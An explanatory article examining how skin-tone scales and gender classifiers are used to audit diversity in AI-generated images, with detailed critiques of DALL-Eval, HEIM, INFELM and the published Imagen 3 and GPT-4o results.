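# Skin-tone and gender-presentation classifiers as measures of diversity in AI-generated images

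## What the classifiers are meant to stand for

Text-to-image models are AI systems that generate pictures from written prompts. Many prompts for a picture of a person, such as "a doctor", don't specify what the person looks like. Auditors use these prompts to find out what kinds of people a model depicts by default, and they usually analyze the pictures with a classifier, which is software that sorts images into categories. To take an invented example, suppose a model generates 100 pictures of "a doctor", and a classifier labels 82 of the faces as light-skinned and 30 as looking female. Most people who saw that result would conclude that the model's doctors are not very diverse.

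Developers and auditors both reason this way. Google Research's *Consensus and subjectivity of skin tone annotation for ML fairness* (2023) lists measuring diversity in image generation among the uses of skin-tone labels. In *DALL-EVAL*, an early audit that took the same approach, Cho, Zala and Bansal (2022) asked several models for "a person who works as" each of 83 professions, then repeated the requests with "a man" and "a woman". They generated nine images per prompt, used software to label the gender and skin tone of the people in them, and compared the proportions with an even distribution.

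### From pixels to diversity

Measuring diversity with these classifiers takes four inferences, each with its own assumption: from pixels to a label, from the label to a perceived group, from the group to its share of the images, and from the shares to diversity.

The classifier infers skin tone from the colour of the facial pixels, and gender from some mixture of face, hair and clothes. Anyone who trusts its labels assumes that lighting, make-up and colour grading have not changed them, and that the classifier makes mistakes about equally often on every kind of face.

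Using a label such as "tone 8" to stand for "dark-skinned people" assumes that human viewers would sort the same faces in the same way. Using it to stand for "Black people" also assumes that the boundaries of the colour category roughly match those of the social group. In this second use, skin tone is a proxy, something researchers measure in place of what they want to know.

A hundred pictures is a small sample. If the model's true share of dark-skinned doctors is 20%, chance alone can easily put the count anywhere between 12 and 28. The software also skips pictures in which it finds no face, such as one of a surgeon in a mask, which biases the count unless the skipped pictures have the same mix of groups as the rest. Mislabelled faces also distort the shares unless the errors cancel out.

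Judging whether these shares are diverse requires a standard. Cho and colleagues used an even spread, which on a ten-step skin-tone scale means a tenth of the doctors at each step. That probably matches no country's population. An auditor could instead compare the pictures with practising doctors, the population of the user's country or the world's population, and the same 82 light-skinned faces would look better or worse depending on the standard. All of these standards also assume that skin tone and gender are the differences that matter. A hundred doctors could be spread evenly over both and still all be thirty years old, slim and dressed like American hospital staff.

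Two terms from measurement theory help distinguish these failures. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same answer, and valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. A child's shoe size can be measured very reliably, and across a whole primary school it even tracks reading ability, because older children have bigger feet and read better. Within a single class, where the children are about the same age, it is almost useless for judging who reads well. A skin-tone classifier could likewise give the same face the same label every time, but follow race closely in one set of images and not in another.

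### What a label could be about

People often use race, ethnicity, ancestry and skin tone interchangeably in everyday speech, and a label might refer to any of them. *Race, pigmentation, and the human skin barrier* describes race as a concept for groups of people who share distinct physical characteristics, such as skin colour, and ethnicity as cultural expression and identification. Ancestry is where a person's forebears came from. Family records or DNA can show it, but a face is a poor guide to it. Skin tone in an image is only the apparent colour of the skin.

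*Melanometry for objective evaluation of skin pigmentation in pulse oximetry studies* (Vasudevan, Vogt and colleagues, 2024), a review from the US Food and Drug Administration, reports that ethnic and geographic categories correlate only moderately with the amount of melanin, the main skin pigment, in the outer layer of skin. *Human Skin Pigmentation* traces the habit of inferring one from the other to the naturalist Carl Linnaeus, who in 1735 divided humanity into four groups by colour and assigned each a temperament.

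Race can be further divided into the race a person claims, for example on a census form, and the race other people see. *Pigmentocracies* (Telles, Flores and Urrea, 2014) separates the two because discrimination depends mostly on how others classify someone.

A similar distinction applies to gender. Gender identity is a person's own sense of being a woman, a man, both or neither. Gender presentation is the gender that a person's clothing, hair, face and body suggest to a viewer. The two often match, but an image shows only presentation. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) examined three commercial gender classifiers and found no documentation on whether "male" and "female" referred to gender identity or biological sex.

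A person in an AI-generated image has no ancestry, self-reported identity or sense of self, so nobody can mistake their race or gender in the way one can with a real person, who could be asked. Everything about the generated figure is a perceived attribute, a trait that a viewer or a program ascribes to it. A label for the figure can be right only in the sense that it agrees with what viewers would see.

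This applies to skin tone too, though less obviously. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026), an audit of two commercial image generators, corrects for lighting to separate "aesthetic rendering from underlying pigmentation". A generated face has no pigment, so the correction, though reasonable, can only recover the tone that a viewer would infer after allowing for the light.

The race that viewers see in a generated figure depends on who the viewers are. Barrett, Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Skin Deep*, point out that every society draws the visible boundaries of race differently, and that annotators who label strangers rely on their own view of the categories. A figure whom viewers in Chicago call Black might strike viewers in Salvador as *pardo*, the Brazilian census's mixed category. A classifier trained on American labels reproduces, at best, American judgements. An image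 generator used worldwide has no single audience, so there may be no single answer to how viewers would see a doctor it depicts.

### Three scales and what each was for

Audits of generated images express skin tone on scales that their makers designed for other jobs.

Thomas Fitzpatrick, a dermatologist at Harvard, devised his skin-type scale in 1975 to help doctors choose a first dose that would not burn patients receiving a new psoriasis treatment, which combined a drug that makes skin sensitive to light with ultraviolet A radiation. As Vasudevan and colleagues recount, his system covered "persons with white skin" and relied on a questionnaire about how the patient reacted to sun, without regard to skin colour. Dermatologists later added types V and VI for brown and black skin. According to *Clinical and Biological Characterization of Skin Pigmentation Diversity*, types I to IV are based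 on the skin's response to ultraviolet light, while types V and VI are based on pigmentation or ethnic origin. The six types therefore follow two different criteria. They also have no official colour palette, so an engineer who assigns a type from a photograph has no standard to check it against. In *Limitations of Fitzpatrick Skin Type as a Proxy for Skin Color*, an editorial in a dermatology journal, Garg and McMichael (2026) criticise researchers and clinicians for still using the scale as a stand-in for skin colour and race, and call for a return to its original role of estimating response to ultraviolet light.

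Ellis Monk, a Harvard sociologist who studies colourism, the unequal treatment of people by skin tone, including among people of the same race, created the ten-step Monk Skin Tone scale. According to Harvard Gazette's *Teaching algorithms about skin tones* (2022), Monk and his wife were expecting a child in 2019 and wondered what skin tone it would have, and she urged him to make a proper scale. His fieldwork in the United States and Brazil informed the final choice of colours.

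Google adopted the scale in May 2022 for products such as photo software and image search, to check that its systems worked for people with darker skin. The ten steps were a compromise because, according to Google's *A closer look at the research*, people who label images could hardly use a 40-step palette consistently. To test the scale, Google and Monk asked thousands of American adults how well various scales represented them, and respondents felt better represented by Monk's than by Fitzpatrick's. *Which Skin Tone Measures are the Most Inclusive* describes a survey of this kind, in which 2,214 people in the United States compared both scales with a 40-shade cosmetics palette.

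Those surveys are decent evidence that Americans can find their own skin tone among the ten colours, but they don't show whether those colours correspond to racial groups. Monk's own research gives a reason to doubt that colour alone would be enough to identify those groups. Monk (2021) observes that colourism involves racialised physical features in general, not only skin tone.

The PERLA palette comes from survey research. The Project on Ethnicity and Race in Latin America, which began in 2008, aimed to study racial inequality in countries where a single census category such as *mestizo* (mixed) can cover most of the population. According to PERLA's *The Color Palette*, the researchers took eleven tones from internet photographs and tested them in the field. Interviewers then matched each respondent's face to a tone without showing the respondent the palette. Telles and colleagues call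 skin colour "an important supplement to ethnoracial identification" because it may better reflect how others see a person's race.

Of the three scales, PERLA's is the closest to what an image audit needs, because it records a stranger's judgement of a face. But PERLA's interviewers also asked respondents how they identified and could compare the answers with their own ratings. An image audit can't make that comparison because generated people can't be asked how they identify.

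When the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, switched to the well-tested PERLA palette, its staff found two versions in circulation. *Implementing the PERLA Skin Tone Scale in the GSS* (Wells, 2026) reports that tones 1 to 3 of the official version were tones 2 to 4 of the other, so "PERLA 3" could mean either of two colours unless the version was specified. The survey's previous scale had put between a third and a half of all respondents in its lightest category. The staff expected the official PERLA palette to do much the same, and they added a twelfth, very light tone for American use.

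### How skin type replaced race

*Gender Shades* made skin tone a standard variable in tests of computer vision. Joy Buolamwini, then at the MIT Media Lab, and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft Research, tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that predict a person's gender from a photo of their face. They suspected that the products failed more often for some people than for others, and to test this they had to decide how to group the faces.

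"Gender Shades" grouped faces by skin type and gave two reasons for not using race. People within one racial category can look very different, so a test on lighter-skinned Black faces could miss failures on darker-skinned ones. Racial categories also differ between countries and change over time within them. Skin type also had a physical connection to the suspected failures, because camera makers tune default settings to expose light skin.

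Buolamwini and Gebru collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A surgical dermatologist made the final decision on each person's Fitzpatrick skin type. Buolamwini and Gebru then pooled types I to III as "lighter" and IV to VI as "darker", because a type estimated from a photograph can easily be off by one. They labeled gender from names, titles and appearance, and stated that the labels referred to people perceived as women or men. The three products had error rates of 20.8% to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

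The pattern persisted among the South African members alone, whose portraits were consistent in quality, so differences between the countries' photographs do not fully explain it. But Buolamwini and Gebru wrote that dark skin may be associated with facial shapes or ways of displaying gender that were scarce in the products' training data. If that is right, skin type was partly a proxy in *Gender Shades* too.

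A light–dark split suited Buolamwini and Gebru's study unusually well because they had deliberately picked countries at opposite ends of the range of skin tones to make the two groups distinct. Generated images may not divide so clearly, and faces near the middle of the range could be classified as either light or dark.

*Gender Shades* also counted the people in two existing face collections by skin type, and found that 79.6% of one and 86.2% of the other had lighter skin. Skin type was itself a suspected source of error in the paper's product tests, but when it is used to count who appears in a collection, it begins to stand for who those people are. Audits of image generators adopted this second use. Google Research moves from the first use to the second within a few sentences, citing *Gender Shades* on the failures of vision systems and then recommending skin-tone labels for measuring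 diversity in generated images.

Cho and colleagues use the Monk scale to classify skin tone rather than infer race. They argue that race is a social and political concept without a biological basis, and that anyone who infers it from appearance may get a person's racial identity wrong. Balestri adds the practical advantage that software can measure skin tone as a continuous quantity.

The argument about identity is a good one for photographs of real people, but it is much weaker for generated people, who have no racial identity to misjudge. The objection that viewers disagree about race still applies, though one would have to test whether they disagree less about skin tone. Cho and colleagues also do not extend the identity argument to gender. They sort generated people into male and female by appearance because, they say, humans cannot reliably judge a wider range of genders by looking.

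Barrett and colleagues reviewed 50 computer-vision papers from 2017 to 2022 that labelled skin tone and found that a significant number still conflated it with race.

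## How software assigns a skin tone and a gender to a generated face

Auditors must label every face before they can count faces by skin tone or gender. They usually assign skin tone by measuring colour, and gender with a model trained to classify pictures of people. Some newer skin-tone classifiers combine colour measurement with a trained model.

### Measuring the colour of a face

The program first has to find a face. Balestri kept only the largest face in each picture. Ding, Bent and Wendell (2026), in *GLEaN*, blended many generated portraits of the same role into one composite face. They threw out pictures with no detectable face or with the head tilted or turned too far to one side. This makes sense for blending, but the remaining pictures also supplied the average skin tone and share of women for each role, so a role that the model tends to draw in profile would lose many pictures.

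The next step is to mask out everything on the face that isn't skin. Balestri and Ding et al. both used Google's Face Mesh, which places 468 landmark points on a face. Balestri drew an outline around the cheeks, jaw and nose, extended it over part of the forehead, and cut out the eyes, eyebrows, nostrils and mouth. A cruder method selects every pixel in the picture whose colour is typical of skin, without detecting a face first, so it can easily include a wooden desk or a beige wall.

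The colour of a skin pixel depends on the light as well as the skin, so some pipelines include a correction for lighting. Balestri first evened out the contrast in lightness and blended the result half and half with the original image. He then treated the brightest background pixels as white and rescaled all the image's colours to match. This removes the effect of yellow light if the wall behind the person is white, but makes the skin too blue if the wall itself is yellow, and a generated image has no real wall to check.

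Cho and colleagues instead used a model called TRUST, which estimates the light in the scene and the face's albedo, the colour of its surface without the effect of lighting.

The program then reduces thousands of skin pixels to one colour. Ding and colleagues took the median. Balestri sorted the pixels into four clusters of similar colour, took the largest clusters until they covered at least 36% of the skin, and averaged their centres. This keeps glare and deep shadow out of the result. But on a face lit from one side, the 36% might come entirely from the bright half.

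### Turning a colour into a category

Most pipelines express the colour in CIELAB. As *Clinical and Biological Characterization of Skin Pigmentation Diversity* explains, the International Commission on Illumination established this system in 1976 to correspond to human vision. L* is lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white. The a* axis runs from green to red, and b* from blue to yellow. Three formulas turn these coordinates into something an auditor can use:

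Colour difference: ΔE = √[(ΔL*)² + (Δa*)² + (Δb*)²]

Hue angle: h = arctan(b*/a*)

Individual typology angle: ITA = arctan((L* − 50)/b*)

The colour difference is the straight-line distance between two colours in CIELAB. A program computes it between the face and each reference colour on a scale, then assigns the face the nearest reference colour. Balestri's paper gives this formula in one place and a newer one, CIEDE2000, in another. CIEDE2000 corrects for regions where distances in CIELAB don't match the differences people see, so the two formulas could put a borderline face in different categories.

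The hue angle describes whether skin leans towards red or yellow. It is 59° when a* is 12 and b* is 20, and a blush that raises a* to 18 lowers it to 48°. Scales that run only from light to dark do not measure this difference.

The typology angle combines lightness with yellowness and leaves out a*. *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, a study of devices that measure blood oxygen, gives the usual categories: very light from 55° up, light from 41° to 55°, intermediate from 28° to 41°, tan from 10° to 28°, brown from −30° to 10°, and dark below −30°.

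A face with an L* of 65 and a b* of 20 has an angle of arctan(15/20), or 36.9°, which is "intermediate". If dimmer light lowers L* to 57 and nothing else changes, the angle is arctan(7/20), or 19.3°, and the same face is "tan".

Holding b* fixed is a simplification, because dimming a light makes colours less vivid as well as darker. If the light on this face drops by about 27%, less than half a stop on a camera, L* falls to 57 and b* to about 18. The angle is then 21.2°, which is still "tan". The colour of the light also affects the angle. If L* stays at 65 and a yellow lamp raises b* from 20 to 30, the angle falls to 26.6°, which is also "tan". On skin with an L* below 50, yellower light raises the angle instead, so the face counts as lighter.

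This sensitivity matters less in the medical settings where researchers usually use the angle. In the pulse oximeter study, researchers took four readings from the back of each patient's hand with a handheld spectrophotometer, which supplies its own light. An image audit has to calculate the angle from the pixels alone.

The category limits are also conventions. According to *A colorimetric comparison of sunless with natural skin tan*, the original classification had five categories, the darkest being "brown", and the range of skin colours published with it came from a large White sample. *Wound imaging software and digital platform to assist review of surgical wounds* suggests that "dark" can mean anything below 28°. Under that definition, dimming the light moved the example face into the "dark" category.

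The order of the arithmetic can also change the skin-tone category. *Generation of skin tone and pigmented region‐modified images* averages the colour of the skin and then computes one angle, while the wound study computes an angle for every pixel and averages the angles. If a face has an L* of 76 on one cheek and 48 on the other, and a b* of 20 on both, averaging the colour in CIELAB first gives 31.0° ("intermediate"), while averaging the two angles gives 23.4° ("tan").

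### The gap in the middle of the Monk scale

Assigning each face the nearest Monk tone is also a problem because the ten reference colours are not evenly spaced. In their audit *INFELM*, TikTok researchers Jin, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared the distances between neighbouring Monk colours in RGB (the red, green and blue values a screen uses) and found that tones 5 and 6 took up most of the range. In their example, matching by nearest colour assigned tone 6 to most of a varied set of faces.

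Switching to CIELAB doesn't fix this. Google publishes a reference colour for each tone, and the typology angles of the middle ones follow from those colours:

| Monk tone | L* | b* | Typology angle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 87.6 | 17.7 | 65° |
| 5 | 77.9 | 23.1 | 50° |
| 6 | 55.1 | 26.7 | 11° |
| 7 | 42.5 | 20.5 | −20° |

A program that picks the tone with the nearest angle will assign tone 5 or 6 to every face between about −5° and 57°. That range includes all the "light", "intermediate" and "tan" categories. Matching by colour difference has a similar problem, because tones 5 and 6 are 23 units of lightness apart and a lot of photographed skin falls between them.

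Ding and colleagues' results seem consistent with this. They matched 40 composite portraits to the nearest Monk colour in CIELAB, and the supplement to *GLEaN* lists no portrait lighter than tone 5. The doctor, the software engineer and the receptionist are all at 5. Someone who reads "5 out of 10" as a medium skin tone would probably be surprised by the pictures. The ranking of the portraits may still be informative, since the convict and the deportee came out at 9, but the numbers are hard to interpret.

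### Models that learned from labelled faces

No formula converts pixels into gender or race, so auditors who want those labels use models that learned them from examples.

FairFace is a collection of about 108,000 photographs, mostly from Flickr, that crowdworkers sorted by apparent race, gender and age. Its makers balanced it across seven race categories: White, Black, Latino, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Indian and Middle Eastern. Auditors also use the name FairFace for the classifier its makers trained on these photographs. *Ethical-Lens* (2024), which proposes a way to curb malicious uses of open-source image generators, ran the classifier on every face in its test pictures and compared the shares of each gender, race and age group with an even distribution.

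DeepFace, the open-source library that Balestri used, bundles face detectors with models for gender, age and race. Its race model was trained on FairFace's photographs but puts East and Southeast Asian faces in one "Asian" category. Its gender model was trained on photographs of celebrities.

FairFace and DeepFace both give a probability for each category, and auditors normally keep only the most probable one. Neither classifier has a category for unclear faces. A face that scores 51% "woman" counts the same as one that scores 99%, and a face that some viewers would call Latino and others Middle Eastern gets one label or the other. Balestri treats DeepFace's labels as "consistent proxies", not as ground truth.

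### Labels from captions and questions

OpenAI trained its CLIP model on 400 million internet pictures and their accompanying text. CLIP converts pictures and phrases into lists of numbers, and training made each picture's numbers similar to those of its own text. An auditor can therefore compare a face with "a photo of a man" and "a photo of a woman" and choose the label whose phrase is more similar to the face. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) describes how researchers turn these similarities into the probability that a label applies.

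The supplement to *GLEaN* shows the calculation. For each picture, Ding and colleagues computed the similarity to four phrases for men, such as "a male face", and four for women. They averaged each set, divided the two averages by 0.02 and converted them into probabilities that add up to 100%. In their example, the result is 92.3% male and 7.7% female. Working backwards from those percentages gives a difference of only 0.05 between the two averages, on a scale from −1 to 1. Dividing by 0.02 affects how confident the label looks, but not which label wins.

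This method also assigns one of two genders to every image, even a picture of a teapot, because one of the two phrases is always at least slightly more similar to the image.

Ding and colleagues preferred CLIP to DeepFace for labelling individual pictures because CLIP's broader training means it handles different image styles better. For the composite portraits, the main paper names OpenFace as the tool, while the supplement names DeepFace. CLIP has its own skew, however. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* cites an experiment in which researchers used CLIP to search a standard photo collection with gender-neutral descriptions, and about 64% of the pictures it returned showed men. This result also depends on who is in the collection, so it doesn't prove that CLIP mislabels women, but it is a reason to test CLIP on faces with known labels before using it to count men and women.

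BLIP, a Salesforce model trained on more than 100 million captioned pictures, can write captions for new ones. Auditors can then count words such as "woman" and "he" in those captions. A picture captioned "a doctor in a white coat" gets no gender label. This makes captioning better suited than CLIP to unclear faces, because it can leave them unlabeled, but a caption may also omit gender only because the coat was more noticeable.

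Auditors can also ask a vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text as input, a direct question about the person. Cho and colleagues asked BLIP-2, BLIP's successor, "the person looks like a male or a female?" and checked whether the answer contained either word. They chose the wording that worked best of several they tried. *Ethical-Lens* scored gender, race and age with both FairFace and GPT-4V, an OpenAI model. The question's wording largely determines how the model classifies unclear faces. Cho and colleagues' question offers two answers, and adding "or is it unclear?" would probably leave more pictures unlabelled.

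### DALL-Eval

Cho and colleagues' DALL-Eval used several of these methods in successive versions between 2022 and 2023. The first version measured racial bias. The second measured skin tone on the Monk scale instead, to avoid guessing anyone's racial identity. Cho and colleagues preferred the scale's ten tones to a split between light and dark because a two-way split hides more of the variety in skin. The third version classified gender with BLIP-2 instead of CLIP, and estimated skin tone with a pipeline that corrects for lighting instead of one that averaged raw pixel colours.

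Before choosing BLIP-2, they tested the candidates on a standard collection of face photographs, where BLIP-2 got the gender right 82% of the time and CLIP 66%. On generated pictures, BLIP-2 agreed with a human expert 99.2% of the time, but that figure covers only pictures in which the expert found the person's gender reasonably clear. BLIP-2 may also have relied on clothes, since the pictures it was given showed them along with the face. Stable Diffusion, one of the models they audited, put suits on 35% of the people it drew for prompts about "a man" and on 19% for prompts about "a woman".

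The automated methods did much worse on skin tone. Cho and colleagues trained two annotators on example photographs until their answers were on average 0.61 Monk steps from the reference labels. They then compared the annotators' ratings of 78 Stable Diffusion pictures with the results of four automated methods. The best method found the face, estimated its albedo, computed the typology angle and chose the closest Monk tone. It was off by 2.25 steps on average, matching the annotators exactly on 3% of faces and coming within one step on 25%. The other three methods averaged raw pixel colours and were off by about three steps.

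The published percentages for the best method fit a total of 59 faces, not 78. Presumably the face detector failed on the rest.

Cho and colleagues then audited the image generators minDALL-E, Karlo and Stable Diffusion. They scored bias as the average difference between each category's share and an even share. This score can range from 0 to 0.5 for two genders and from 0 to 0.18 for ten skin tones.

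On gender, minDALL-E scored 0.20, Karlo 0.35 and Stable Diffusion 0.36. All three drew more men than women when the prompt left gender open. Stable Diffusion drew all nine engineers as men and all nine receptionists as women. Karlo and minDALL-E drew nearly the same overall share of men, about 61% and 62%, but Karlo scored much worse. It drew some professions as all men and others as all women, and these cancel out in the overall share.

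On skin tone, all three models scored about 0.17, close to the maximum of 0.18. Nearly every face measured as tone 5 or 6, regardless of profession, and Cho and colleagues concluded that the models marginalise very light and very dark skin.

The conclusion about light skin is hard to accept, because the typology angle would put a wide range of faces at tones 5 and 6. If the method gave nearly every face a 5 or a 6 while the annotators' ratings were more than two steps away on average, the annotators must have placed many of those faces nearer the ends of the scale, but the published test doesn't show which end. The lack of dark faces is somewhat more believable, because tone 7 starts at around −5° and the method could have assigned it, though someone would still need to check it by eye.

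### HEIM

In *Holistic Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models*, Lee, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023) applied similar measurements to 26 models. Their benchmark, HEIM, covers twelve aspects of image generation. To test for bias, they prompted the models for photos of people's faces, such as a chef's or a poor person's.

For each prompt, HEIM uses eight images. CLIP labels each one by comparing it with "a photo of a male" and "a photo of a female", and the gender score is the distance between the share labelled female and one half. For skin tone, the program selects skin-coloured pixels with a colour rule and finds the nearest of the ten Monk tones. The skin-tone score sums the differences between each tone's share and one tenth. Cho and colleagues tested and dropped a very similar method, a colour rule followed by averaging, which was off by 3.03 Monk steps and never matched the annotators exactly.

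The small sample is also a problem, because eight pictures can't cover ten tones. The best possible set therefore scores 0.4 rather than 0, and the worst, with all eight at one tone, scores 1.8. A model that drew every tone with equal probability would score about 0.86 on average by chance. Averaging over many prompts makes the score steadier but doesn't bring that average closer to 0.

Lee and colleagues summarise the results as win rates, meaning how often a model beats a randomly chosen competitor. DALL-E 2 was among the worst models on gender bias, with a win rate of 0.10, but better than most on skin-tone bias, with 0.76. Win rates don't measure how far a model is from an even spread of genders or skin tones, so one model would still come first even if all 26 drew almost only light-skinned people.

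minDALL-E came first on gender, with a win rate of 1.00, and did well on skin tone, with 0.86. It was also among the worst at matching the prompt. Lee and colleagues note that the less biased models may not be the best at following prompts or at realism. Part of the explanation could be the measurement. When a face is a smear, CLIP still has to choose a gender, and its choices may be close to random, which looks like balance. HEIM can't settle this, because it had people rate realism and fit to the prompt but left gender and skin tone entirely to software. Where Lee and colleagues did compare automated scores with human ratings, the correlations were between 0.39 and 0.59, which they call weak.

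HEIM's scores are also hard to compare with DALL-Eval's. For the same labels, HEIM's gender score would equal DALL-Eval's, but its skin-tone score would be ten times as large, because HEIM adds up the differences and DALL-Eval averages them. *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) reviewed 36 papers and found that bias metrics vary from study to study.

### How ethnic categories entered a skin-tone classifier

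Jin and colleagues built INFELM's classifier to fix the errors of methods like HEIM's. They argued that colour alone is unreliable because of lighting, image style and the uneven Monk scale, and that information about face shape would help.

The researchers used an image generator, Realistic Vision 5.1, to produce faces with varied features. They started from the five race categories that the US Office of Management and Budget set in 1997: White, Black or African American, American Indian or Alaska Native, Asian, and Native Hawaiian or Other Pacific Islander. They added a South Asian group and generated 2,000 training faces and 400 test faces for each of the six groups. The prompts varied body shape, gender, age and lighting.

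They trained a small neural network to sort these faces into the six groups. Its final answers weren't what they wanted. They kept the features that the network had learned to extract from a face in order to tell the groups apart, and fed them into the skin-tone classifier together with the face's 15 dominant skin colours. The training objective for the combined classifier was

L = αL_ft + (1 − α)L_st

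where L_ft penalises errors about the facial group, L_st penalises errors about the skin tone, and α sets the balance between them.

Jin and colleagues acknowledge the limits of racial categories and say that they used them only to ensure a baseline of diversity in the training data. That is hard to defend because, through the training objective, the categories also determined which facial features the network learned to extract, and those features help determine the skin tone assigned to a face. Two faces with identical skin colours could get different Monk tones if the network associates one face's features with African faces and the other's with European ones. Cho and colleagues had switched from race to skin tone to avoid inferring race from faces, but this method makes that inference part of measuring skin tone.

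The group examples are also images that Realistic Vision generated when prompted for a member of each group, such as a Native American. INFELM later audited the same generator and gave it one of the two worst skin-tone bias scores among nine models.

INFELM's classifier agrees with human labels much better than HEIM's method does. On a set of synthetic faces that people had labelled on the Monk scale, INFELM reached a precision of 90% when an error of one step still counted as correct, compared with 36% for HEIM. Some of that gap is due to training, since INFELM's classifier was trained on more than 9,000 labelled faces from the same collection and HEIM's method was trained on none. Jin and colleagues also mention that facial features influence human annotators when they judge skin tone. If so, a classifier that uses facial features could come closer to the annotators' labels partly by copying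 that influence.

INFELM reintroduces racial terms in its results, where it groups the ten Monk tones into five bins called Light, Yellow, Tan, Brown and Dark. "Yellow", which covers tones 3 and 4, is an old racial label for East Asians.

INFELM also tests whether images match prompts that specify a person's appearance, such as "a black CEO" or "an Asian firefighter". To check the firefighter with a skin-tone classifier, someone has to decide in advance which skin tones count as Asian. Across the nine models, the average error was 67% for skin tone and 3% for gender. Jin and colleagues attribute the skin-tone errors to inaccurate descriptions of skin tone in the image generators' training captions, but a poor mapping from ethnicity to skin tone would produce the same kind of error.

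## What Google and OpenAI reported about their own image models

Google and OpenAI have also run classifiers on images from their own models and published the counts, Google for Imagen 3 in 2024 and OpenAI for GPT-4o's built-in image generator in 2025. Each company compared the new model with one of its older models and reported that the new one produced images of a wider range of people.

### Google's two tests of Imagen 3

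Google's technical report *Imagen 3* (2024) describes two tests. In one, which the developers ran while building the model, they gave it generic prompts that call for people, and classifiers sorted the images by perceived gender (masculine or feminine), perceived age (under or over 30) and skin tone. For skin tone, the developers merged the Monk scale's ten tones into four bins: 1–3, 4–6, 7–8 and 9–10.

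A separate team ran the other test to help decide whether to release the model. The team generated 100 images for each of 140 professions, or 14,000 images per model, and sorted them by the same attributes.

| | Imagen 2, generic prompts | Imagen 3, generic prompts | Imagen 2, professions | Imagen 3, professions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monk tones 1–3 | 69.2% | 63.6% | 71% | 59% |
| Monk tones 4–6 | 21.9% | 18.1% | 24% | 27% |
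| Monk tones 7–8 | 8.1% | 16.7% | 5% | 13% |
| Monk tones 9–10 | 0.8% | 1.6% | 0% | 0.3% |
| Feminine | 32.7% | 37.5% | 30% | 36% |

In both tests, Imagen 3 generated fewer light-skinned people and more women than Imagen 2. The two darkest tones stayed very rare, and 0.3% of 14,000 images is about 40 pictures. The share of tones 4–6 fell for generic prompts but rose for prompts about professions, so the direction of a change can depend on the prompts.

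Google also analyzed gender and age together in the profession test. Of the faces that looked feminine, 86% looked under 35, compared with 60% of those that looked masculine. For Imagen 2, the figures were 94% and 64%. Separate counts of gender and age would not have shown this pattern. The gender figures include only images that the classifier labeled with high confidence, and Google doesn't report how many it left out.

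Google doesn't describe its skin-tone classifier either. It was probably trained on faces that people had labelled, because it put around two thirds of the faces at tones 1 to 3. A program that matched pixels to the nearest Monk colour would hardly ever choose those tones. Imagen's skin tones therefore shouldn't be compared with those in DALL-Eval, where nearly every face measured as 5 or 6.

### Prompts that always produce the same kind of person

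Overall shares can hide prompts that always give the same gender, as Karlo's did in DALL-Eval. Google's developers therefore also counted prompts with homogeneous outputs, where every image fell into the same category. They wanted to avoid rewarding a biased model just because the test set had as many stereotypically feminine prompts as masculine ones.

| Prompts with homogeneous outputs | Imagen 2 | Imagen 3 |
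| --- | --- | --- |
| Gender | 50.0% | 15.5% |
| Skin tone | 25.9% | 19.7% |
| Age | 36.2% | 25.9% |

The overall share of feminine people rose by less than five percentage points between the two models, but the share of prompts that produced only one gender fell by more than two thirds. On age, the overall split moved slightly away from balance, from 55.6% to 58.2% under 30, while fewer prompts produced a single age group. A reader who saw only the overall shares would probably underestimate how much the model had changed.

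The percentage of homogeneous prompts depends on how many images the model generates for each prompt. If a model draws a man 90% of the time when asked for a plumber, the chance that all the plumbers have the same gender is 66% with four images and 12% with twenty. Google doesn't give the number of images per prompt for this test, so the percentages mean little on their own. The comparison between Imagen 2 and Imagen 3 is still valid if both models generated the same number.

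### How the edges of the bins decide the result

With Google's bins, a prompt that produces only tones 3 and 4 counts as varied, because 3 is in the lightest bin and 4 is in the next one. A prompt that produces only tones 4 and 6 counts as homogeneous, because both are in the same bin.

If the aim is to detect visible differences, the bins separate the wrong tones. Tones 3 and 4 are in different bins, but they differ by only 5.5 units of lightness in the reference colours that Google publishes for the scale. Tones 4 and 6 share a bin and differ by 32.5 units. That bin also contains the largest difference between neighbouring tones, from 5 to 6.

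Both results would reverse if the bins were 1–4, 5–7 and 8–10. The same set of 3s and 4s would count as homogeneous, and the same set of 4s and 6s would count as varied. Google doesn't publish counts for the ten separate tones, so nobody outside the company can work out what Imagen 3 would have scored with other bins.

Lighting can also move a face near the edge of one skin-tone category into the next. Balestri cites controlled experiments in which lighting, camera and background shifted apparent skin tone by more than one step on the Monk scale. A model could draw what looks like the same pale man twenty times in different lighting and be scored as diverse. A single wrong label is also enough to make a uniform set look mixed.

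Using all ten tones would remove the arbitrary edges between bins but make this problem worse, because there would be nine boundaries instead of three. Wide bins are a reasonable response to noisy labels, but anyone who uses them should test whether the conclusion holds with different edges, and Google reports no such test.

### OpenAI's comparison of GPT-4o with DALL·E 3

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) covers the image generator built into GPT-4o, the company's multimodal model. OpenAI describes the generator as significantly more capable than the earlier DALL·E 3 series. DALL·E 3 was a separate model that ChatGPT used when a user asked for a picture.

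OpenAI used underspecified prompts, which leave a person's appearance open. Some asked for an individual, such as "a doctor", and others for a group, such as three construction workers. For race, OpenAI used FairFace's seven categories. For skin tone it cites the Monk scale but reports four categories, from light to very dark, without saying which Monk tones belong to each. These are the results for individuals:

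| Individuals | DALL·E 3 | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Male | 86% | 79% |
| Female | 14% | 21% |
| White | 90% | 67% |
| Black | 0% | 19% |
| East Asian | 7% | 2% |
| Latino | 1% | 5% |
| Middle Eastern | 2% | 5% |
| Indian | 0% | 2% |
| Southeast Asian | 0% | 0% |
| Light skin | 90% | 59% |
| Medium skin | 10% | 29% |
| Dark skin | 0% | 12% |
| Very dark skin | 0% | 0% |

Most of the change in racial makeup was an increase in Black people. The East Asian share fell from 7% to 2% for individuals and from 13% to 4% for groups, and neither model generated a noticeable number of Southeast Asians. An auditor with only the skin-tone figures would have seen a clear improvement and could not have known that East Asians had become rarer.

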